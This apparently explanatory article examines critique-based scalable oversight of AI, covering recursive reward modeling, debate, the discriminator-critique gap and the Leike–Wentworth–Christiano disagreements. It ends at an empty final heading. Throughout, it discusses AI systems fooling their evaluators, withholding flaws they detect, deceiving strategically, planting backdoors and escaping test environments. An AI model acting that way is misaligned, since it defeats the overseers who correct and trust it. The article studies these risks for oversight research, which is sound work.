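# Critique-Based Oversight of AI: What Proponents and Skeptics Predict, and What Would Change Their Minds

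## What is critique-based oversight, and what do the two sides disagree about?

In critique-based oversight, people judge an AI system's work with the help of criticism from other AI systems, and developers train the system on those judgments. It is one form of scalable oversight, which covers methods for keeping supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot easily judge by themselves. The best-known advocate of critique-based oversight is Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who worked on it at DeepMind and OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Proponents expect evaluators with AI help to keep up with the systems they supervise for long enough to matter. For Leike, that means long enough to hand much of the research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) to AI systems. Skeptics expect that, even with AI help, the work that wins approval will increasingly differ from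 the work that is actually good.

### Where human feedback runs out

Critique-based oversight grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind most chat assistants. A model produces several answers to a prompt, and a person picks the best one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to predict how a person would score new answers. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model until its answers score highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as separating the "what" from the "how", since the user teaches the reward model what counts as success and the agent works out how to achieve it. This saves a lot of labor. OpenAI needed only about 50,000 human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment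 approach* (Leike, 2022).

The reward model can copy human judgment badly. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. Further feedback can fix this kind of failure, because a person watching the game sees the exploit and rates it poorly.

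A different problem arises when the evaluator cannot see the exploit. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that people struggle to catch all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay. A model trained on their judgments may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors they systematically miss. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not help, because the reward model would learn their blind spots more exactly. RLHF works only where people can evaluate outputs accurately, which OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* describes as a fundamental limitation.

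Leike graphs the problem as two lines. As AI improves, the difficulty of the tasks it can attempt rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. Researchers call the difference in ability between the supervised model and its evaluator the capability gap. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes supervising a smarter agent and supervising work on harder tasks as, in some sense, the same problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) still thought the real difficulty lay ahead. He wrote that people can still read and understand what models produce, so alignment research is still running "on easy mode".

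### Critics and recursive reward modeling

A critic is a model that developers train to find flaws in another model's output and describe them in words. Critique-based oversight relies on the assumption that confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A model asked to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention a video game. An evaluator who had missed this can confirm it by reading the story's closing words, "Minecraft Steve".

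Recursive reward modeling (RRM) extends the idea to cases where one round of help is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe it as a repeated procedure. In step 1, developers train an agent $A_1$ on feedback from an unaided user, as in RLHF. In step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate outcomes while developers train agent $A_k$.

Leike reduces one level of this to a game between two players. One agent proposes a plan, $x$, and a second agent names the plan's largest weakness, $y$. The human decides whether that weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly. If the verdict is simply pass or fail, $\varphi(x,y)$ means "the human passes plan $x$ after hearing objection $y$". The proposer wins if $\varphi(x,y)$ holds, and otherwise the critic wins. A perfect proposer therefore looks for a plan that passes whatever the critic raises, written $\exists x\,\forall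 y.\,\varphi(x,y)$. In practice verdicts come in degrees, and the assistance need not be text. $\varphi$ records the human's verdict, which may be wrong, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about how $\varphi$ behaves when $x$ comes from a system that has searched very hard for plans that pass.

For example, a shop might ask a coding model to add discount codes to its checkout, with the rule that each customer may use a code once. The model's program looks up whether the customer has used the code, takes the payment, and then records the use. The program is tidy and passes every test. An unaided reviewer approves it, and the reward model learns that changes like this one are good. But a customer who pays in two browser tabs at nearly the same moment gets the discount twice, because the second lookup runs before the program has recorded the first use. The tests miss this because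 each places one order at a time.

When a critic is added, it reports that two simultaneous orders can both claim the discount and points to the two lines responsible. The reviewer might never have thought of this, but she can check it in a few minutes by reading those lines or by placing two orders at once from separate browser tabs. She accepts the objection and rejects the change, which lowers the coding model's reward and raises the critic's. If the critic had instead claimed, falsely, that the program rejects codes typed in lower case, she could have typed one in, seen it work, and ruled against the critic.

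Some bugs are harder to confirm, because proving that they exist takes a complicated test case and the reviewer cannot tell whether the test case itself is sound. In his 2023 talk, Leike suggested having another assistant look for errors in the test case. He sorts tasks into levels by how much help people need to evaluate them. At level one, people evaluate reliably without help. At level two, they need an assistant whose work they can check directly. At level three, they need an assistant whose work they can check only with a level-two evaluator's tools, and so on up. He thought that level two alone would achieve a lot, but he did not know how to tell what level a given task is on. A model might recognize that a task is above the level its supervisors can check, and pursue its own goals there.

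It is also unknown whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ grow into larger ones in $A_k$ or whether training could dampen them. Leike and colleagues left this question open. They argue that if the errors could be bounded, the case for trusting the whole hierarchy would resemble a proof by induction, in which the bottom level is sound and, if one level is sound, so is the next.

RRM breaks up the evaluation of a task and leaves the task itself whole, though people often misread it as a scheme for cutting a hard task into easy pieces. In the 2018 paper's example, one agent writes an entire fantasy novel, and other agents help the user judge it by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Some objections apply to schemes in which people break up the task itself and a model imitates their reasoning, but they do not automatically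 apply to RRM. RRM has its own weakness because the breakdown of the evaluation must be complete. If no assistant looks at some aspect of the novel, training does not constrain what the author agent does with it.

### Debate, consultancy, sandwiching and the DC gap

Debate is closely related to RRM. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every destination, because each agent has a reason to bring up the most damaging fact about the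 other's answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question and support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With the two-player game above, which has one proposal and one objection, the same judge can go one step beyond NP. With many rounds of debate and perfect play on both sides, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. The theorem also assumes that the judge never misjudges the final step, but human judges make mistakes.

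To test whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for an assigned answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, human judges with limited access to the source text ruled on both debates and consultancies. The judges gave probabilities, so a judge who learned nothing from a confusing exchange could report low confidence instead of guessing.

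Sandwiching tests AI assistance more generally. Non-experts work with an AI system on questions in a field such as law, and experts then supply the ground truth for checking the non-experts' judgments. The AI sits between the two groups in ability, hence the name. Leike finds such experiments useful up to a point. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview, he told Filan that experts are sometimes wrong, and that they disagree too much to supply ground truth on alignment research, the task he cares about most. He also recalled a preliminary trial in which people who could not code tried to use AI help to find problems in programs, but did not know what to ask.

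The remaining measure, the discriminator-critique (DC) gap, needs no experts. Saunders and colleagues distinguish between a model acting as a generator, which produces an answer; a discriminator, which outputs whether an answer contains flaws; and a critic, which describes a flaw in words that a person can check. The DC gap is the difference between the flaws that a model can detect and the flaws that it will describe when asked. Leike told Filan that researchers can measure it by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer, training the model to tell the flawed version from the original, then asking it for a critique and counting how often the critique mentions the flaw. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems that it doesn't tell the human about. OpenAI found such a gap in its first critics.

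Filan objected that if the people who train the critics reward critiques that merely sound convincing, the process may settle on pseudo-critiques, and the discriminator may learn to detect what seems wrong to people instead of what is wrong. A small DC gap would then not be reassuring. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said he wanted to measure the effect, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight catches it.

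### Three claims about evaluation

The case for critique-based oversight relies on the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation". People use it to mean at least three different claims, and much of the argument is confused because they don't say which one they mean.

One claim, the unaided claim, is that people can tell good work from bad without help. Leike discussed it in 2022, in the comments on his proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment*, as it applies to alignment research written by AI. He wrote that if the claim held, plain RLHF should be enough to train the first useful systems. He thought it unlikely to hold, though he was not certain that it would fail for the first such systems. His standard was that people accept no bad proposals. Wrongly rejecting good ones matters less, because a developer can use more computing power to generate others.

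The assisted claim is weaker. It says that with AI help, a person is better at evaluating work than at producing it. Leike defends this claim, and critique-based oversight depends on it. But the claim can be true without being enough, since judging a proof might be far easier than finding it and still be too hard for anyone available. For the training signal to be useful, assisted evaluators must also catch the flaws that matter on the tasks developers want done.

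The unlimited claim is that the assisted claim will keep holding however capable AI systems become. Leike disclaims it, writing in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that RRM "won't scale indefinitely" and only needs to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. He gives counterexamples himself, such as that it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. His position was more ambitious in 2018, when he and his colleagues wanted a method that scales to agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of domains.

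Differing definitions of "scalable oversight" add to the confusion, because two people could agree on every fact about critics and still disagree about whether it works. Leike told Filan that scalable oversight is a portfolio of techniques for using AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks. *Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight* reserves the term for training methods that can scale to superhuman intelligence, which makes the unlimited claim part of the definition.

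Some popular arguments therefore don't address what Leike claims. Experiments in which unaided reviewers get fooled count against the unaided claim, which he already doubts, and theoretical arguments that assisted evaluation must eventually break down count against the unlimited claim, which he does not make. The open question is how far the assisted claim holds on the particular work that people want to hand over to AI, and whether that is far enough.

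### Who disagrees, and about what

There is no sharp line between the two sides. Leike himself expects that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell sound AI-written proposals from ones that are merely attractive. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher nearer the skeptical end, argued in the same 2022 discussion that training an AI on reviewers' approval automatically rewards strategies for fooling them, so evaluating work is not easier than producing it in the domain that matters. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, stood between them. He rejected Wentworth's general argument and held that recognizing good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, with alignment research "somewhere in the middle". But he also saw many ways in which delegating alignment to AI could fail.

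Wentworth doubts that the training reward will track quality. Others could accept that it will and still worry, because a model that earns high reward in training may have acquired goals of its own that happened to produce well-rewarded behavior there. Researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, applies the distinction to RRM. Outer alignment depends on whether the feedback is sufficient to make the reward model accurate, and inner alignment depends on whether people can look inside the reward model and the agent well enough to prevent deceptive or disastrous behavior. Christiano reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects any system smart enough to help with alignment to also be trying to kill people, an objection that improving the critic would not address.

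Leike replies that the second problem partly reduces to the first. As long as developers have a reward function they can trust in the situations where the system operates, they can notice bad behavior as it happens and retrain. This requires evaluation to work after deployment as well as in training, and it assumes that developers get the chance to retrain. Leike grants that in high-stakes settings, developers must also keep the system from taking unsafe actions before they can correct it. Skeptics who fear a single decisive act of deception see meeting that condition as the whole problem.

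## What do proponents expect to see as models improve?

Leike's answer to the worry about hidden goals depends on a reward signal that developers can trust. Most of the proponents' predictions are about whether people with AI help can keep supplying that signal as models improve. Most of these predictions began as assumptions in technical papers or reasons for optimism in essays and interviews, rather than as forecasts, so turning them into testable predictions takes some interpretation.

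| Prediction | What experiments should show if it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Critics keep pace with generators | As models grow, their critiques catch at least as large a share of the flaws in the work of equally large models | Follows from the recursive scheme in Leike and colleagues, 2018 |
| Assisted evaluators keep an advantage | A person with an AI assistant can reliably judge work that an equally capable model finds hard to produce | *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, 2022 |
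| Models mostly state the flaws they know of | The DC gap is small and stays small | The same essay, and Leike's interview with Filan, 2023 |
| RRM reaches alignment research | People with AI help can tell good AI-written alignment research from bad, even if the method fails on harder work | The same essay, 2022 |
| Honest debaters gain as debaters improve | When both debaters get stronger, the honest one wins more often before the same judge | Follows from the central claim of Irving and colleagues, 2018 |

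Proponents have been least explicit about their prediction that critics will keep pace with generators. The prediction follows from how RRM works. As Leike and colleagues noted, agent $A_{k-1}$ can help train $A_k$ only if helping is a simpler and narrower task than the one $A_k$ is learning. If critics improved more slowly than generators, each new model would produce flaws that critics of its own generation missed, and the reward model would learn to approve them. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing, and Leike concluded that helping human evaluators was easier than he had thought. He suggested this might be because the evaluators weren't very careful, or because even fairly weak models are good at noticing random flaws. If the first explanation is right, the advantage would shrink once evaluators took more care.

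### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Several of the other predictions assume that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed this in 2018 for many tasks, though not all, and allowed that "easier" might mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. They noted that the assumption can fail when a model only has to answer yes or no, because checking the answer can be as hard as working it out. They proposed requiring an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

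By 2022 Leike was calling this a very general principle. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he supported it with examples that vary a good deal in strength, drawn from computing, sport, shopping, employment and academic research.

The computing example concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. If so, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems. But because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, this is little evidence about hard problems in general. Nobody knows a way to give a short proof that a network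 has no such route for every network that lacks one, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The claim "this program has no security holes" is more like the claim that no route exists than like a proposed route. A critic can disprove it by pointing to one hole, but a critic's failure to find a hole doesn't show that the program is secure unless the critic would have found any hole that existed.

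Sport has a similar selection effect. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match they could never play in. Leike attributes this to the need for a game to be easy to judge if it is to be worth watching, which suggests that sport is unrepresentative.

Consumer products are a better test, because people buy many things that they can't easily judge. Comparing two smartphones takes far less skill than building one. Dietary supplements are harder to judge, because buyers can't measure the active ingredient without lab equipment. Leike notes that poor products often flood the supplements market, some with less of the ingredient than the label claims and some with contaminants. Both kinds of seller want the buyer's approval, but only phone buyers can detect a bad product. Skeptics expect roughly the same result as in the supplements market from AI systems trained on approval.

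Leike argues that performance reviews must carry some information, even though a company can't put as much effort into judging an employee's work as the employee puts into doing it. Otherwise, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped reviews would outcompete the rest. This shows at most that managers do better than chance. Employers also see results over months or years, whereas a reviewer who scores a model's output during training often has to decide on the spot.

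### The NeurIPS figures

Academic research is the example closest to the work Leike wants to automate. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, once had two committees review the same papers independently. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce, while four reviews at three hours each take 12. The committees still made the same decision on whether to accept 77% of the papers.

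Two committees that decided by lottery would also agree often, because both would reject most papers. If each accepts a fraction $p$ of papers at random, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Leike gives no acceptance rate, so the table below assumes three plausible ones. If the committees disagree on 23% of papers and accept equally many, then 11.5% of all papers are accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second. The last column is calculated from that figure.

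| Assumed acceptance rate | Agreement by chance | How far 77% goes from chance toward perfect agreement | Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 28% | 43% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 39% | 54% |
| 30% | 58% | 45% | 62% |

The reviews contain real signal, as Leike says. Assuming each committee accepts 25% of papers, a paper that one committee accepted had a 54% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 25% in a lottery. But the committees would agree on about 85% of rejections and only about half of acceptances, so they disagree most about which papers to accept. This is a problem for Leike, whose standard is that people accept no bad proposals.

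Leike also cites 94% agreement on accepting the papers that reviewers rated highest, those chosen for talks or spotlights. If this means that the second committee accepted 94% of the papers the first had rated this highly, then reviewers recognize outstanding work very reliably. If it instead means that the committees agreed 94% of the time on whether a paper deserved a talk or spotlight, the figure means little. Assuming 3% of papers were chosen, two committees choosing at random would also agree 94% of the time. Leike's wording fits the first interpretation better.

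Even high agreement would not show that the reviewers were right, since committees with the same fashions and blind spots will agree on papers that are wrong. Leike accordingly limits his conclusion, saying the principle holds at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Supervising AI research also requires that the approved papers be sound.

### Where Leike expects the principle to fail

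Besides signatures, the 2022 essay gives the example of encryption. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard for others to tell whether a file of scrambled data contains one.

Work designed to fool the evaluator may also be much harder to judge than ordinary work. Go programs that play far better than any person still lose to simple exploits. Leike's example from alignment research is a method for planting a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know about the method could read the training code and miss an important flaw. Leike thinks judging such work might still be easier than producing it, but he doesn't claim to know. The exception matters because training models on approval may produce such work.

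Leike is also unsure about code that reviewers cannot run. The reviewer of the checkout program could run it and confirm the critic's objection by placing two orders at once. If developers suspect a program might break out of its test environment, they have to review it carefully before they run it. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can always decide from a program's code whether it will behave in a given way.

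Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, even a human researcher who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. That would be a bad outcome, but this doesn't show that the research is easy to judge. In the same essay, Leike writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, which is evidence that some of the research is hard to judge. When Filan raised the lack of consensus in 2023, Leike replied that it showed the problem was hard and the field immature, and that judging the research was easier than doing it, though still not easy.

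### Flaws that models can detect

Critics only help if they report the flaws they can detect, so the gap between detecting and reporting flaws (the DC gap) matters a lot to Leike. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he called the first measured gap surprisingly small and said his team had since struggled to produce a clear one on toy tasks or on a code dataset built for the purpose. He took this as a sign that models are quite good at saying what is wrong with their own work, but he worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

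The measurement assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can detect. Leike defended this assumption to Filan with a deliberately unrealistic calculation in which a single neuron registers whether a piece of code is buggy. Each labeled example rules out about half of the remaining candidate neurons, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. GPT-2 would need about 18 examples, since it has about 300,000 neurons, as Leike said in another 2023 interview, with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Real models spread information across many neurons, so they would need more. But training adjusts every part of the model at once, and Leike thinks a model would find it very hard to hide relevant knowledge from that process.

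A model may also have knowledge that it cannot put into words. It might have a reliable hunch that a number is prime, write code that depends on it, and have no evidence to offer. Leike thinks the assistant should point out the missing evidence and people should throw the code away, even if the hunch was right. Developers then lose some good work and may have to run slower code, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. A company selling a chatbot might not be able to accept this loss. Leike thinks a project to automate alignment research could, because its system doesn't have to compete in a market.

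### A system good enough to do alignment research

The assisted claim only has to hold up to a certain point, because Leike has stopped looking for a permanent solution to alignment. He wants to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. He told Wiblin that nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that people alive today may not be able to work it out. Aligning the next generation of models is substantially easier. If people can do it, a system as capable as those people should be able to do it too, and each generation could then help align the next. At every step, developers must be confident that the new model is aligned enough to trust with the research.

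According to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a system built for this goal could be worse than people in most fields, and it would not need an internet connection, a lasting memory or long-term goals of its own. It could also fail to mention some flaws in a proposal, as long as people had another way to find them. But its research would shape how developers build the next generation, which gives a misaligned system a way to gain power over people. Leike therefore wants this research to get more scrutiny than ordinary output.

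How much automation helps depends on how much work people still have to do. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks and the rest take as long as before, output per person rises by a factor of at most $1/(1-f)$. Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold gain, 99% a hundredfold gain and 99.9% a thousandfold gain. Leike told Filan that he wanted 99% or 99.9%. Part of the remaining work is evaluation. If each project took 1,000 hours of work and people spent 12 hours reviewing it, as they do for a NeurIPS paper, the gain could not exceed about 83 times even if everything else were automated.

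Leike proposed giving the system small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, so that it would never need to pursue long-term goals. Filan doubted that the work could be divided this way, because choosing the next experiment well requires some grasp of the whole problem. Leike answered that developers could put the wider goals in the prompt and have a person judge whether the suggestion looked better than any that person could have thought of. The plan then depends on an especially hard kind of evaluation, since nobody can run a test that shows whether a research direction is promising.

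In 2023, Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave 15%, but that market was on whether the team would succeed within four years, which Leike considered much harder.

### What other proponents expect

Proponents of debate expect that if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the honest side will do better as models improve, because a stronger opponent is more likely to find the reply that exposes a false claim. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

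In one of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some huge number $x$, and Bob disputes her total. Alice must then say how many lie below $x/2$, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and Bob picks out a false one. They keep halving the range until Alice's claim is about a single number, which the judge can test. If $x$ has $n$ binary digits, this takes about $n$ rounds, even though the range contains about $2^n$ numbers. If Alice lied at the start, she loses however clever she is, as long as Bob always knows which count is false.

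That condition is demanding, since Bob might need an enormous calculation to know it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identified this as a limit of the original theory, which assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. The 2018 method did not, because a liar could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the final result was very unlikely. Work on the honest side's difficulties continued in 2025, when the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to avoid obfuscated arguments (cited in *Debate is efficient with your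 time*, 2026).

Whether honesty wins also depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues argue that once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice, but they leave open whether people are good enough. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and as debaters get stronger, a dishonest one might exploit this tendency better than an honest one could correct it. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge's view still swings back and forth at the end of the debate, the method isn't working.

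The 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, while two debaters could see the whole image. Each debater committed to a digit, one true and one false, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to an answer in advance. The 59.4% and 88.9% figures aren't quite comparable, since in the debate the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. The debaters also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas people arguing in words can make false statements. In the same year, Leike and colleagues asked whether lying stays harder than telling the truth when the judge can't easily check the statements, and whether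 people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

Christiano also developed amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, the model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Irving and colleagues found that amplification and debate should be similarly powerful in theory. Basic amplification, though, relies on people to think of the right subquestions, while debate gives each side a reason to find its opponent's weak points. Christiano has been more cautious than Leike about how easily people can judge alignment research.

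Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, is associated with the more limited expectation that researchers can measure progress on oversight before models surpass experts. He and his colleagues proposed sandwiching experiments for this purpose in 2022. Leike has doubts about sandwiching but also favors measurement. He told Wiblin that he had bets on which oversight methods would work best but wanted to try them all, because measuring would be much better than arguing.

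### What Leike still expected in January 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike kept the goal of an automated alignment researcher. He argued that developers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. If people can work out how to align superintelligence, he argued, so can a model at their level. He also still expected steady, measurable progress, with the automated researcher emerging from many small improvements to existing models, so that developers could adapt their safeguards along the way.

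His plan no longer depended on assisted evaluation of every kind of research. His team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and he now argued that much of alignment research could be automated anyway, because researchers can score the results. In scalable oversight, for instance, they can calculate how much of the gap between weak and reliable supervision a method closes. Where no such score exists, he suggested training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many ideas and then filtering the findings. He added that decisions about taste took up a very small fraction of his team's time. By the formula above, leaving those decisions to people would still allow a large gain, as long as evaluating everything else still took little effort.

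The 2022 design involved little agency and did not require running arbitrary code. By January 2026, some of that caution had also gone. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing almost all of the team's research code and carrying out standard workflows mostly on its own.

The essay does not mention recursive reward modeling, and Leike's expectation about evaluation is now closer to the unaided claim, which he had doubted in 2022. He wrote that researchers would be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher was doing, because alignment research is their own field. Following the work requires less than catching every bad proposal in it, but he did not expect researchers to be able to do even the former once models went well beyond human level.

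## What do skeptics expect to see, and why?

Skeptics disagree with Leike on different points, so they predict different failures. Wentworth and the computer engineer Wei Dai expect problems from the start on any work that lacks clear standards. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who worked together on debate, found an obstacle that appears only when arguments get long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects any system able to help to be dangerous already.

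### Selecting for approval

Wentworth argues that training on approval rewards ways of fooling the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people optimize it hard enough. The problem can arise even with careful reviewers, because everyone has blind spots. Most authors never find their reviewers' blind spots, but training amounts to a long search for them.

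How much damage the search does depends on how the reviewer's errors are distributed. Suppose a proposal's score is its quality plus the reviewer's error, and the two follow independent bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and $s$ for error. A proposal that scores $t$ then has an expected quality of $t/(1+s^2)$. If $s=1$, expected quality is half the score. Harder selection still finds better work, though on average the work is not as good as its score suggests, and a critic that halves $s$ raises expected quality to 80% of the score. But suppose the errors are usually small and very occasionally enormous, because a few proposals exploit a blind spot and score far above anything honest work could reach. Nearly all the top scorers are then exploits, and selecting harder eventually brings the winner's expected quality back down to the average for all proposals.

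Wentworth thinks alignment research is like the second case. He replied to Christiano that mathematics, physics and computer science are easy to judge because they have robust formal concepts, which he calls "True Names". The formal definition of a proof, for example, leaves a persuasive writer nothing to exploit. He argued that even in physics, evaluation stops being easy where nobody has a good mathematical formulation of the phenomenon. Alignment researchers have no such formulations for the things they care about most. If he is right, assisted evaluators will do well where the concepts are precise and badly where they are not, even if the task looks simple.

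Christiano disagreed. He thought people could recognize a robust formulation much more easily than they could invent one, so a field that lacks them could have AI systems propose some. He also thought Wentworth was treating "recognition is not trivial" as if it meant "recognition is as hard as generation".

In a later exchange, Wentworth said his argument requires only one important property to be hard to verify, provided people need that property to survive the system. His candidates included strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way ours does. A critic answered that developers can catch many simpler forms of deception, and could use what they learn to study the subtler forms or to stop building such systems. Those lessons would help if the simpler forms resemble the ones that matter.

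### Counting the proposals that only look right

Wentworth also gave a reason to expect bad proposals to outnumber good ones. Among all possible ten-page documents, some would seem like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, with or without AI help. Requiring those documents to actually be good adds another complicated condition, and in such a large space each complicated condition shrinks the number of qualifying documents exponentially.

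Another participant in the 2022 discussion illustrated this with made-up numbers. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps $2^{1{,}000}$ of them are coherent English, $2^{200}$ of those are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and $2^{100}$ of those are correct. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so getting from all strings to the promising proposals takes 9,800 bits, and getting from promising to correct takes another 100. Selecting harder for appearance can't provide those last 100 bits, because every remaining candidate already looks promising. Picking at random among the promising proposals would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ tries.

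More careful review reduces the shortfall. A further comment gave a guess that $2^{300}$ proposals might pass a quick check during training, while $2^{250}$ might pass a day of review by Christiano, $2^{200}$ a month and $2^{150}$ five years. Even the five-year review would leave the process 50 bits short, with odds of about one in $10^{15}$.

Christiano replied that the argument applies just as well to human authors. If it worked, almost everything people write that looks like good alignment research would be persuasive but bad, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The calculation doesn't take the author's intelligence into account, which he took as a sign that it had missed what matters. He suggested imagining what would happen if people delegated the work to sociopathic humans instead.

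Wentworth answered that human authors, unlike the reviewer, know how they arrived at the proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the output. If they explain their thinking well, an audience that knows what to look for gets some of the same benefit, since a whole line of thought is harder for a person to fake than a result. He expected an AI's thinking to be so unlike ours that faking a human-looking line of reasoning might be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

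The 100 bits are few compared with what language models already learn. On the same numbers, coherent English is one string in $2^{9{,}000}$, and models produce it almost every time because they got those 9,000 bits from their training data. So the size of the gap matters less than whether anything in training distinguishes correct proposals from merely promising ones. Imitating existing human research might supply some of the bits, and one participant noted that a model trained only to imitate wouldn't be under pressure to fool anyone. Experiments might supply more. The participant who made up the numbers also thought the bits could plausibly come from somewhere.

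Proponents and skeptics expect different things from critics. Christiano conceded that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he expected good work to rapidly become easier when the evaluation is long and similarly informed critics point out holes. Wentworth accepted that much of their disagreement was about whether better evaluation helps before it is nearly perfect.

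### Arguments that persuade too easily

Leike had pictured a researcher with a sound solution who could convince nobody. Dai thought it more likely that people would be convinced too easily by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws, and he offered the histories of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Formalizing the arguments is very difficult, and people would still rely on informal arguments that the formal concepts match what they care about. If people did learn to distrust their sense of a good argument, they could keep looking for flaws, and for flaws in the alleged flaws, without knowing when it was safe to stop and run the system.

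Christiano replied that recognizing a good cryptosystem is clearly easier than designing one, and that the same is true of attacks, good formalisms, and good arguments that a formalism is inadequate. People often make mistakes, but he thought that many of Dai's cryptographic examples had fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have looked for something better if AI labor had made the search easy.

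Dai then guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took something like 10% of the effort people had already spent learning what a cipher must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how differences between inputs carry through to the outputs. Even after all that work, nobody knows how to prove AES secure. He suggested that if someone worked out how to recognize a truly secure cipher, finding one would be trivial compared with the work that came before.

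Christiano and Dai can both be right about cryptography, because they count different work. Christiano compares the effort of judging a new cipher with the effort of designing one, in a field that already has standards. Dai also counts the effort of developing those standards. In alignment research most of that work is still to come, so Dai's comparison seems more relevant to the research that Leike wants to hand over first. Dai thought that cryptography was easier than alignment and that philosophy was probably a better comparison. If he is right, reviewers will confidently approve informal arguments with hidden flaws, and a critic will help only if the reviewer can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

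### Obfuscated arguments

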